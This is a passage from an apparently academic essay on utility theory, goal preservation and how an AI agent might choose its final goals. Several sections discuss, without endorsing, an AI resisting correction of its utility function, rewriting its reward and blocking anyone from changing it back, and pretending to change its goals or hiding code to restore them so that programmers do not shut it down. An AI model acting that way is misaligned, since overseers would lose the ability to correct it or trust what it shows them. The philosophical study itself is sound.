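Thornley describes agents that have no utility function, while Shah can construct one for any agent. These positions are compatible because the two count different things as outcomes. If outcomes are things like eggs and albums, the claim that rational agents maximise utility rules out some behaviour, and the woman with the album is a plausible counterexample. If outcomes are entire histories, the claim is true of every agent and rules out nothing. So the claim is either open to serious doubt or empty, unless its defenders add a rule for telling outcomes apart, such as Broome's or Pettit's.

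Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's conclusion is often taken too far. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others even if it rules none out. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants, and that inventing desires to explain its behaviour doesn't show that it has them.

Her example is a shopping assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership no better than the one it had for $5. An observer could explain these purchases by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to the gym's sales software. But if it wants only a good membership and more money for its owner, it is defeating its own purposes and has something to gain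 by changing.

This reply depends on something like the realism about desire described in the previous section. Grace defends the distinction between wants and behaviour by comparing two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are behaving identically, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off in the end. The comparison makes it plausible that real internal conflicts lie behind some behaviour. It is less clear what would count as a preference inside a machine, and Grace admits she has no exact account of it.

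### Where pressure for coherence comes from

Grace suggests three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change the agents that exist. She works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

In self-reform, an agent notices that its preferences conflict and revises them, as the self-directed paperclip agent did before it settled on its goal. To do this, an agent must be able to detect the conflict and must care about it. Grace is not sure that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that such creatures often do.

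The pressure can also come from whoever makes the agent. Designers who want useful machines will try to remove self-defeating behaviour, and a training process that rewards results will tend to penalise an agent for repeatedly undoing its own progress. Even a coherent agent can face this pressure. Suppose an assistant values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. It is coherent because it cares what day it is. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has reason to change the assistant.

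The third route is competition. An agent that loses 3 units every time it meets a clever trader will end up with less than a rival that loses nothing. This argument is most plausible for money, energy and other resources that almost any agent needs. Competition gives an agent a motive to manage those resources consistently, but no particular motive to settle a conflict among its final goals that doesn't reduce them.

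Grace thinks a more coherent agent would also be more goal-directed, because reform usually starts from the preferences the agent already has. A creature that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, rather than come to crave one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also waste less. A company that goes through three chief executives, each with a different strategy, gets less done than it would under any one of them. On this view, twitching creatures are possible, but few processes of reform would produce them.

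Grace acknowledges two limits to this argument. People still make the choices that Allais described, even though the pressure could have worked on them for hundreds of thousands of years. And the pressure may have nothing to act on in a system without anything like preferences. Her argument is compatible with Shah's. Shah argues that being intelligent doesn't imply having goals, while Grace describes what may happen to an agent that already has goals and finds that they conflict.

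All three routes in Grace's argument act against waste. An agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's rule wastes nothing, so none of the routes pushes it to fill the gaps. The pressure is strongest against cycles, where the agent does lose money. It is a much weaker reason to expect that every advanced agent will end up with a single utility function.

### Practices, thick values and evolved motives

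Some writers reject the maximising picture altogether. *After Orthogonality*, an essay published in the online AI magazine The Gradient in February 2026, argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. Instead, people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, which have their own standards for doing them well. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more excellent mathematics by opening up problems and methods for others. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly.

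The formula is meant to prevent a familiar kind of disaster. For example, scientists who only wanted to maximise belief in what they took to be the truth might use fraud, bribery and threats. To promote science scientifically, they have to submit their work to others, who can find its errors. The essay argues that this check is a large part of what makes cooperation in science possible. It works only where acting well now generally helps people to act well later, which the essay calls the material efficacy condition.

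The essay's own decision procedure for qualities like kindness still involves maximising, since the agent chooses the act with the highest sum of two utility functions. One scores the kindness of the act itself, and the other scores the kindness expected to follow from it, with a lower maximum. Suppose the act can earn up to 10 points and its effects up to 3. Visiting a lonely friend might score 8 + 1 = 9. Spending the afternoon training volunteers for a helpline might score 7 + 3 = 10, so the agent would do that. Terrorising a town into lifelong kindness could score no more than 0 + 3 = 3, however much kindness resulted.

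An agent that picks the highest total is maximising expected utility at each choice. Its utility function gives weight to how the agent acts as well as to the results, which the axioms permit. So the essay gives a good reason not to build agents that maximise some quantity in the world by any means available, but the theorem also applies to the kind agent it describes.

Elsewhere it departs further from the standard theory. It argues that there are only arbitrary answers to questions such as whether someone who admires Aristotle's philosophy should want to fill the universe with copies of classical Greek thought. A philosopher needs to compare ways of continuing philosophy, but not to rank every possible universe by how much philosophy it contains. This means accepting large gaps in one's preferences, which Thornley's argument suggests an agent could do without being open to a money pump.

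The essay leaves some hard cases open. Buying a pen seems to be part of doing mathematics, but it is unclear whether turning the Earth into computers to finish a proof would be. A machine devoted to one couple's marriage on Mars might likewise treat everyone else as raw material. The proposed remedy is for virtues such as kindness and honesty to govern every practice. A reader commenting on The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objects that the framework treats imposing outside standards on a practice as wrong, yet imposes human standards on machines. This objection is especially strong for an agent that is supposed to choose its own goals.

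Another objection is that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person may put career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same in both cases. A ranking also can't easily show that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for, how it supports other values and what would count as improving it. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

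This shows that a utility function leaves out the agent's reasons for its preferences, which it would need if it wanted to reconsider its goals. If it learned that honesty had stopped producing trust in some setting, it could not work out from its ranking alone what to revise. But this does not show that a rational agent would break the axioms, since two people with the same complete ranking can both satisfy them, whatever their reasons.

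Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 alignment papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Their sample may lean towards preference-based methods, because they drew it from papers that cite four influential works, several of them on training models with human feedback. Still, the finding suggests that much of the field adopted the maximising picture without arguing for it.

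Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that a single utility function could describe any realistic agent. Natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as pain, taste, fear and attachment. These mechanisms deal with different problems over different timescales and often conflict, and an animal never combines their outputs into one score. Heylighen compares this to a shopper who cares about price, safety, beauty and much else but could not say whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or only one and a half times.

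He also argues that no physical system could compute the value of everything that might follow from its actions. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns would have to examine 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to cover every line of play, and the real world is far messier than chess.

The computational argument is weaker than it seems, because an agent can fit a utility function without calculating anything. Even chess programs, which do calculate, play superbly after scoring only a small selection of positions. The evolutionary argument is stronger, though it describes how animals came to be and does not establish what an ideally rational agent would be like. Animals have survived with conflicting motives that share no common scale. An artificial agent that began with similar motives would have to deal with any cycles in its preferences that lost it resources.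 If Thornley is right, it could leave many of the remaining comparisons unsettled and still avoid every dominated choice.

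## Whether a rational agent can change its final goal

An agent that repairs a cycle in its preferences gets more of what it already wanted. But if it gives up a final goal, there may be no one left pursuing that goal. According to the finality argument, a rational agent will therefore never give up a final goal. If that is right, the paperclip maximiser that chose its own goal could never decide to give up making paperclips, however long it deliberated.

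### The finality argument

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. Bostrom calls the resulting instrumental goal "goal-content integrity" and thinks almost any intelligent agent would have it.

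The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rational agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its present final goals best.
2. An intelligent agent can foresee that if it changes its final goals, it will afterwards work for the new ones.
3. Its present goals will then fare worse than if it had kept them.
4. So a rational and intelligent agent will not choose to change its final goals.

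Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is considering switching its goal to staples. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paperclips and no staples. If it switches, it will make 5 paperclips and 500 staples. The machine still cares only about paperclips when it makes this choice, so it ignores the staples, compares 100 paperclips with 5, and keeps its goal. A staple-making machine would refuse to switch to paperclips for the same reason. The argument applies equally to every goal, so an agent's refusal to change its goal is no evidence that the goal is worth having.

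Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so intelligence alone would not lead it to see the other goal as better. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Wolfgang Totschnig, whose objection to this argument comes up in the next section. Dennis identifies two conditions for the argument to work. The agent must care about nothing except maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. People often fail the second condition. Someone might take a dull job to pay for her painting and find ten years later that she cares about promotion and has stopped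 painting, though she never chose this change.

The argument applies only to final goals. A paperclip maximiser will still switch from steel to aluminium if aluminium gets cheaper. New behaviour also doesn't always mean a new goal. The shopping assistant that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays has the same utility function all week, because the day is one of the function's inputs.

A rational agent may sometimes have reason to change even a final goal, because a goal does not always fare worse once the agent drops it. Bostrom lists four exceptions, two of which depend on how other agents react. The third concerns agents with preferences about their own goals. For example, someone who wants to be moved by compassion gets what she wanted by acquiring that motive. In the fourth, part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, so the agent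 may do better by deleting it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several final goals, self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the whole set. The same is true of preserving a goal. A man who wants a promotion and more time with his children is more likely to get the promotion if he keeps wanting it, but his life may not go better by the standard of everything he wants. This is a problem mainly for agents that have not settled how to trade their goals off against one another. A utility function that covers all of an agent's goals already includes the trade-offs, so an agent that maximises it would usually gain nothing by dropping one.

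Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts undermine those arguments. The difficulty is easy to miss when the goal is to make paperclips, because paperclips are easy to count. It is less obvious what it would mean to promote the goal of being a good friend, or whether someone who stopped caring about friendship would have less of it or would simply no longer have it as a goal.

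### Three ways to score the future

Now suppose that the machine can rewrite its own utility function, so that each time it acts on the world it also selects the function it will use next. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled agents of this kind and found that Omohundro's conclusion depends on how an agent scores its future. All their agents maximise a sum of the form

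value = E[u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + …].

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories of everything the agent has done and observed up to each future step. The function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and E stands for the probability-weighted average. The number γ, which is also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The agents differ in whose function they use for u and in how they predict their own behaviour:

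- A realistic agent uses its present function, and predicts what it will really do after any change.
- An ignorant agent also uses its present function, but predicts that it will go on acting according to its present plan, whatever it does to itself.
- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function that it will have by then.

Here is how each of them would score the choice between paperclips and staples if one staple is worth as much under the new function as one paperclip is under the old.

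| Agent | Score for keeping | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Keep |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 500 | Switch |

The realistic agent reasons as the finality argument says it should. The ignorant agent expects to keep making paperclips whether or not it switches goals, so it doesn't mind switching. If it switches, it will make 5 paperclips instead of the 100 it expected. It satisfies the argument's first premise but not the second.

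The hedonistic agent prefers staples to paperclips, but it can do better than either by adopting a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. If γ is 0.9, its total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They imagine a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function. If the program is hedonistic, it will set its utility permanently to 1 and then only have to prevent anyone from changing it back. If it is realistic, it will leave the function alone, because it predicts that a version of itself satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

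They also prove that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself. If a new version of the agent would act worse, by its present function, in some situation that might arise, adopting that version has a lower expected score than staying the same, so an agent that maximises the score won't do it. It may still rewrite itself to run faster, for example, as long as its choices remain equally good. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that refusing to change is one of the best policies, which is also true of the ignorant agent. The new proof covers every policy that is best for a realistic agent.

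The result supports goal preservation less than it may seem to. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology that an agent maximising this function performs well by that measure. They don't show that rationality requires an agent to be realistic. They also assume that an agent's self-modifications can't affect what it observes, which rules out other people reacting to them, and that its utility function ignores them, which rules out preferences about its own goals. These assumptions exclude most of the cases in which Bostrom expected agents to change their goals.

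A realistic agent has drawbacks too. It will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned what people value, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning, because it judges later versions of the function by its current, rough version. An agent built to work out its own goals would have the same incentive to stop at its first attempt.

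### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies how often an agent would want to keep its goals if we knew nothing about what they were. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. This means that we have no reason to expect any one outcome to satisfy her more than another, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than average by a given amount as to like it less by that amount, and that we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes the others.

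Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or she can change her desires, which will lead her to choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize and is equally likely to prefer a or b. If she prefers a, she will get it either way, so she has no reason to keep her desires or to change them. If she prefers b, she has to keep her desires to get it. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires and never has a reason to change them.

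Sia might also care about whether her desires change. She then has three outcomes to compare: a with her old desires, b with her old desires, and a with new desires. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever of a or b she prefers. Changing them is best only if she prefers a with new desires to both other outcomes, and the chance of that is less than 50%. If the three outcomes have the same range and spread of possible values, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds.

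The bias arises because Sia has two prizes to choose from if she keeps her desires but only one if she changes them. More generally, Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires favour choices that allow more choices later. He does not find a similar bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and he considers desire preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals.

In other situations Sia does better by changing her goal. Suppose her only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes her want only to push the left one. If she pushes left, she will push right next, then left again, and so on, so every other push is one she originally wanted. To keep her goal, she would have to push only the right button or push nothing, so she would never push the left one.

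Gallow does not estimate how common such situations are, so his result doesn't show how often a real machine would preserve its goals. He also grants for the sake of argument that a machine's desires would be random, though he thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Sia judges the change by her present desires, as a realistic agent does. The result shows which way such an agent is likely to lean, but not whether advanced machines will be agents of that kind.

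### Changing goals to strike a better bargain

An agent that other agents can observe may have a strong reason to change its final goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine programmers who discover that their experimental paperclip maximiser has become much more intelligent and consider turning it off. The machine could promise to care about their welfare, but it knows it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and the programmers probably know this too. So it instead changes its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips.

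Suppose the machine would make 60 paperclips if it changed its final goal and none if it were turned off. Making the change would then serve its old goal better. The only part of the finality argument that fails in this case is the premise that the old goal fares worse after a change.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they expect most such cases to meet. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The first condition can be met because changing the function can itself be part of the behaviour that gets better results by the old one. Otherwise, the agent could apparently just adopt the better behaviour and keep its function. In one of their examples, a villain threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change what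 you want, and he has a brain scanner, so you can't satisfy him by acting as if you had changed.

Promises work in a similar way. Suppose a machine will gain 10 units if Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that will reduce its total by 3. Once she has cooperated, it has no reason to give her the reward. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so the machine gets nothing. If the machine first changes its function to subtract 5 units for breaking its word, and lets Alice see the change, she can rely on it to keep its promise. She then cooperates, and the machine ends up with 7 units by its old function.

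Changing its goals can also help an agent in a negotiation. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. An agent that has visibly made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, though if both agents have done this, they will get nothing. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips and let its enemies find out. They would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

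These advantages depend on other agents having some power over the machine. A machine far stronger than everyone else wouldn't need to change. A weaker machine would do even better by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal, so its partners have reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake. (The programmers in the story are lucky that their machine thought it would probably get caught.)

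A series of goal changes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each item. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave 10 of each item, while giving in would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared function, war scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and giving in scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. Both agents therefore give in, and the former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips. By its original function, war would have scored 10 and giving in 0.

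The agent judged each change by the goal it had at the time, as the finality argument requires, so that rule alone does not preserve a goal over a series of changes. Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip maximiser made the first change, it should have insisted on never making another that would be a loss by its original function. But this makes it a less reliable partner, since the thumbtack maximiser might worry that the paperclip maximiser could easily lose its new fondness for thumbtacks.

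Miller and colleagues do not think agents would tamper with themselves merely to get a high score. If a machine abandons its task and drives up the reading on an internal meter, they say we were wrong about its goal, and that its goal was a high reading all along. That may describe the chess program with the bug well, especially if it had always cared more about its score than about winning. But if we revise our account of an agent's goal whenever the agent seems to abandon it, no agent can ever change its final goal, and the finality argument becomes true by definition.

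### The timing problem

So far, every argument has used the old goal to decide whether a change is rational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They call instrumental rationality means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. An agent is means-rational if it doesn't neglect the required means to a goal it has, and they argue that an agent that drops its goal doesn't neglect any such means.

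Suppose the machine spends Monday making paperclips, drops the goal that night and spends Tuesday making staples. On Monday it does everything its goal requires. On Tuesday there are fewer paperclips than there might have been, but the machine no longer has the goal of making them, so it can't be failing to pursue that goal. In a similar example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. She drops this goal on Monday night, and when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. There seems to be no time when she fails to pursue a goal she has.

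Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping a goal isn't irrational. They accept that keeping a goal is usually rational, because an agent normally has a better chance of achieving a goal if it keeps it. They don't predict that machines will drop their goals.

Critics replied that the mistake happens earlier, when the agent decides to change its goal. In a version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. Her mistake is on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue but doesn't do what she knows is necessary. She does nothing wrong on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall.

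Southan and colleagues had anticipated this. They agree that depriving oneself of the means to one's goal is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it goes unachieved. The critic answered that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. People can fail through bad luck without being irrational, or succeed despite being irrational. Someone who has to catch an early train and doesn't bother to set an alarm has made a mistake that night, even if a noisy neighbour wakes her in time. So even if Marian has stopped caring by the time her wall goes unpainted, that doesn't show she was rational the day before.

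I would put the critic's point to the test by changing who does the painting.

Suppose Marian has hired a colleague to finish the wall, and the button keeps the colleague interested in the job. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, she clearly should press the button. The original case differs only in that Marian herself paints on the second day. If she wants a blue wall, it shouldn't matter whose motivation she has to maintain, so the exception is hard to defend for goals about how the world turns out.

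Changing a final goal is easier to defend when the goal depends on the agent's continuing to have it. Someone who plans to play tennis on Saturday may want to play only if she still feels like it by then. If she loses interest on Friday and doesn't play, she hasn't missed out on anything she wanted. Ronya's goal of eating cake could easily be like this, which may be why her case seems more convincing than Marian's.

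One critic counted zero failures if Ronya keeps her goal and eats the cake, and one if she drops the goal and declines the cake. Southan answered that the second count should also be zero, because she no longer has the goal when she declines. He suggested that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still treat a future failure as irrelevant because it won't have the goal by then. This makes every goal conditional on the agent still having it, like the tennis player's. Some goals are like that, but Gandhi's objection to murder isn't.

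Another objection was that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. Suppose that two actions each produce 10 paperclips, and that one of them also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. An agent that cares only about the next 10 paperclips will have no preference between the actions, but one that cares about its lifetime total will avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan replied that his argument does not depend on short-sightedness. He also rejected a comparison with the hedonistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe, because those agents change their goals to get a higher score, whereas he claims that an agent may change its goal without gaining anything.

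The dispute is partly about what a goal is. Southan defines a final goal broadly, as something an agent pursues for its own sake, and he doesn't want to assume that a superintelligence would care about its goals as people do. A critic objected that a goal nobody cares about achieving is hardly a goal. If an employee tells his boss that he has the goal of finishing a report but has no desire to finish it, he isn't being honest. If having a goal involves a settled tendency to choose whatever will bring it about, that tendency will also work against deciding to abandon the goal.

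### Permission, requirement and prediction

There is still something right in the timing problem. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* (Way, 2010) describes the wide-scope view as the claim that people must either intend the necessary means to their ends or not intend the ends. On this view, someone who gives up an end complies with the requirement as fully as someone who takes the means. If Marian simply stops wanting a blue wall, she never both wants it and refuses to do what it takes to get it. But she does both if she still wants it and decides to let the desire lapse tomorrow. So instrumental rationality permits an agent to stop having a goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent may choose to get rid of the goal while still having it.

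The finality argument does establish a requirement for agents that rank all the ways the future might go and can foresee what they will do after a change of goal. If such an agent prefers 100 paperclips to 5, it contradicts its own ranking by making a change that leads to 5. The same requirement can make it necessary to change goals, as when the programmers are about to turn the agent off. The requirement is weaker if the agent's preferences have gaps. Suppose a machine cares about both paperclips and staples and has no preference between getting 100 paperclips and getting 5 paperclips plus 500 staples. It can adopt staples as its only goal without choosing anything it likes less, just as the woman in Thornley's example can give up her Fabergé egg for her wedding album.

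Neither argument is enough to predict what a machine will do. A machine that is rationally permitted to drop a goal isn't necessarily likely to drop it, and a rational requirement to keep a goal predicts behaviour only if the machine meets that requirement. One of Southan's critics argued that future AIs will probably protect their goals because people protect theirs, current AIs already seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a different kind of argument. It depends on how people build the machines, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent, including ones quite unlike today's.

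The finality argument also does not cover an agent that decides on some basis other than its present final goals, because the argument's first premise is that a rational agent always chooses what best serves those goals. An agent that could ask whether a goal was worth having, and act on the answer, would not fit that premise. It would need some source of reasons besides the goal under review.

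## How an agent could choose a final goal for a reason

Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether paperclips are worth making and gives them up. If it stopped because paperclips do little for human happiness, then it seems to have cared about human happiness all along and made paperclips only as a means to it. If it had no reason to stop, its goal merely changed.

It seems that no agent can reason its way to a new final goal. If an agent revises its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls this problem Hume's dilemma, after Hume's thesis that beliefs change what people pursue only with the help of a desire they already have.

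In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) restates the dilemma for machines that learn. A hammer blow to the head might happen to improve someone's thinking, but she would not have learned from it. Learning requires feedback about errors, and an error is a gap between how things are and how they should be. So a learner must already have some standard of how things should be. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, came to value its queen more than its knights. It could learn this because it already had the goal of winning, and it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. However many games it played, it could not learn that winning was the wrong goal.

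Some machines could start out unsure what their final goal is. In an example of Bostrom's, the goal is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. The machine considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability, say 3% to U₁ and 17% to U₂. It then acts on the weighted average, 0.03·U₁ + 0.17·U₂ + …. As it learns more about Bostrom, the probabilities shift and its behaviour changes. But Bostrom concedes that its final goal stays the same and that only its beliefs about the goal change. An agent that chooses its own goals is in a harder position, because it has no envelope to form beliefs about, and it isn't obvious what would take the envelope's place.

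### Do staples count as paperclips?

Petersen's proposed solution to the dilemma starts from how much the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open. It doesn't specify whether staples or C-clamps count. It also doesn't specify whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long and can't hold any paper, if it would snap the first time anyone used it, or if it is an ordinary clip but the machine has already turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used the clip, into more clips. The machine needs answers before it can get far. If staples count, it may make almost nothing else, since each one takes so little wire.

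Suppose it decides that staples do count. It has then settled what it was pursuing, rather than simply swapping one goal for another or finding a new means to its goal, since staples aren't a way of getting paperclips. According to specificationism, at least some practical reasoning works like this, by making vague ends more definite. Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins gave the key statements of the view in 1962 and 1975, and Petersen takes his definition of it from Elijah Millgram. Kolnai even held, according to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

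Petersen's human example is Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who gives up hoarding money and takes to spreading good cheer. We can say either that Scrooge acquired a better final goal or that he always wanted to be happy and found a better means. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions, because "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to separate from working out how to get it. A defender of Hume can always name a background goal like this one. But until Scrooge has a clearer idea of happiness, he can't use that goal to decide what to do, and he can reason well or badly about what happiness consists of.

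On this view, the standard for choosing well is overall coherence. The agent revises its beliefs and goals together so that they support one another, and it can revise any of them. In the simplest case, it removes a contradiction, such as a goal that both demands and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres. Beliefs can also correct goals. A machine that wants to make clips out of a certain material has to change its goal if it learns that no such material exists. Goals also guide beliefs, since a machine that wants stronger and lighter clips has reason to study metals.

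An agent whose goal conflicts with its beliefs can act to achieve the goal or change the goal. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach may fetch a ladder, or she may decide that she never really wanted them. Petersen calls the second response "thinkful wishing" because it reverses wishful thinking by adjusting wishes to fit the facts. This is sometimes sensible, but an agent that can revise its goals to fit its beliefs will be tempted to want whatever is easiest to get. In the extreme case, the hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described adopts a utility function that any outcome satisfies.

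Petersen's two papers differ on whether coherence escapes the dilemma. In 2016 he suggested that coherence is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. In 2020 he allowed that maximal coherence might be such an agent's true and unchanging final goal, which accepts the first half of the dilemma. He added that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must first want other things, such as food or the sight of paperclips, to have anything to fit together. An exact definition of coherence makes it easier to see how much depends on those earlier wants.

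### Scoring coherence

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, supply such a definition. They start with a set of elements, which may be beliefs, goals or possible actions. Some pairs of elements fit together, as an action fits a goal that it would help to achieve, and these pairs have a positive constraint between them. Other pairs clash, such as being in Paris and being in London on the same evening, and these have a negative constraint. Each constraint has a weight, which measures its strength. The agent then divides the elements into those it accepts and those it rejects:

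- A division satisfies a positive constraint if both elements get the same verdict, so that the agent accepts both or rejects both.
- A division satisfies a negative constraint if the two elements get different verdicts.

A division's score is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest score. Often no division satisfies every constraint.

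The question about staples is a small example. Let K be the goal of helping people keep their papers in order, C the goal of making only clips that slide off again, and S the goal of making staples. C and S are rival ways to fill in the original goal, so they share a negative constraint of weight 4. C fits K with weight 3, because people can take clipped papers apart and sort them again. S fits K with weight 2, because a staple holds well but tears the page when it comes out.

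| K | C | S | Satisfied constraints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | reject | C–S and K–C | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| accept | reject | accept | C–S and K–S | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| accept | accept | accept | K–C and K–S | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| accept | reject | reject | none | 0 |

The first row scores highest, so staples don't count. However, the table leaves out the four possibilities in which the agent rejects K. Each of these is one of the rows above with every verdict swapped. Swapping the first row means rejecting K and C and accepting S. C and S still get different verdicts, and K and C still get the same one, so the score is again 7. The agent now makes staples and doesn't care about anyone's papers, but it is exactly as coherent as before.

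The same thing happens in every problem of this kind, because a constraint depends only on whether two verdicts match, and swapping all the verdicts never changes that. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) call this the symmetry property in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, part of a textbook on modelling the mind. They point out that if people judged beliefs this way, someone could reverse all her beliefs, come to think that the Moon is made of cheese, and be no less coherent. For goals, the swap is similar to multiplying a utility function by −1, which turned an agent that feeds people into one that starves them.

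To break the tie, the model has to favour some elements from the start. Thagard and Verbeurgt say that theories of belief should favour observations, because the world helps to cause them. A strict version of the model always accepts the favoured elements. A looser version gives extra points for accepting a favoured element, but can still reject it if too much counts against it.

Suppose that accepting K earns one extra point. The first row then scores 8 and its mirror image scores 7, so the agent keeps helping people with their papers and makes removable clips. If accepting S earns the extra point instead, the mirror image scores 8 and the first row scores 7, so the agent stops helping with papers and makes staples. Moving one point from K to S reverses every verdict, even though the constraints are the same.

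The weights of the constraints also matter. Suppose K has the extra point again, and the agent learns that people rarely sort their papers again but often lose loose pages. It therefore raises the weight between K and S from 2 to 4. The second row now scores 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, while the first still scores 8, so the agent chooses staples. A belief about offices has changed what the agent is trying to make, and the change was not arbitrary, because the old answer would be a mistake under the new weights.

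In this small example, a defender of Hume can fairly say that K was the real final goal and that clips and staples were only ways of serving it. But in the looser version of the model, a strongly conflicting goal with a bigger head start would displace K too. A better defence is that the agent's final goal is the whole set of head starts and weights, and that deliberation only works out what they add up to. The model doesn't refute this, but it shows how an agent could have a reason to give up any one of its goals. That reason must come partly from other things the agent already favours.

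### Where the weights come from

Thagard and Millgram (1995), in *Inference to the Best Plan*, apply the model to decisions about goals and state that the head starts come from outside it, from sources such as biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with other people. Their main example is Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard. When their computer program gives a head start to three goals (increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and keeping himself happy), it favours taking the job. If his own comfort and his family's also get a head start, it favours staying.

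Petersen identifies the man as Howard Raiffa, then at Columbia, and invents scores to show the difficulty. The last two columns of this table give weighted sums of the scores.

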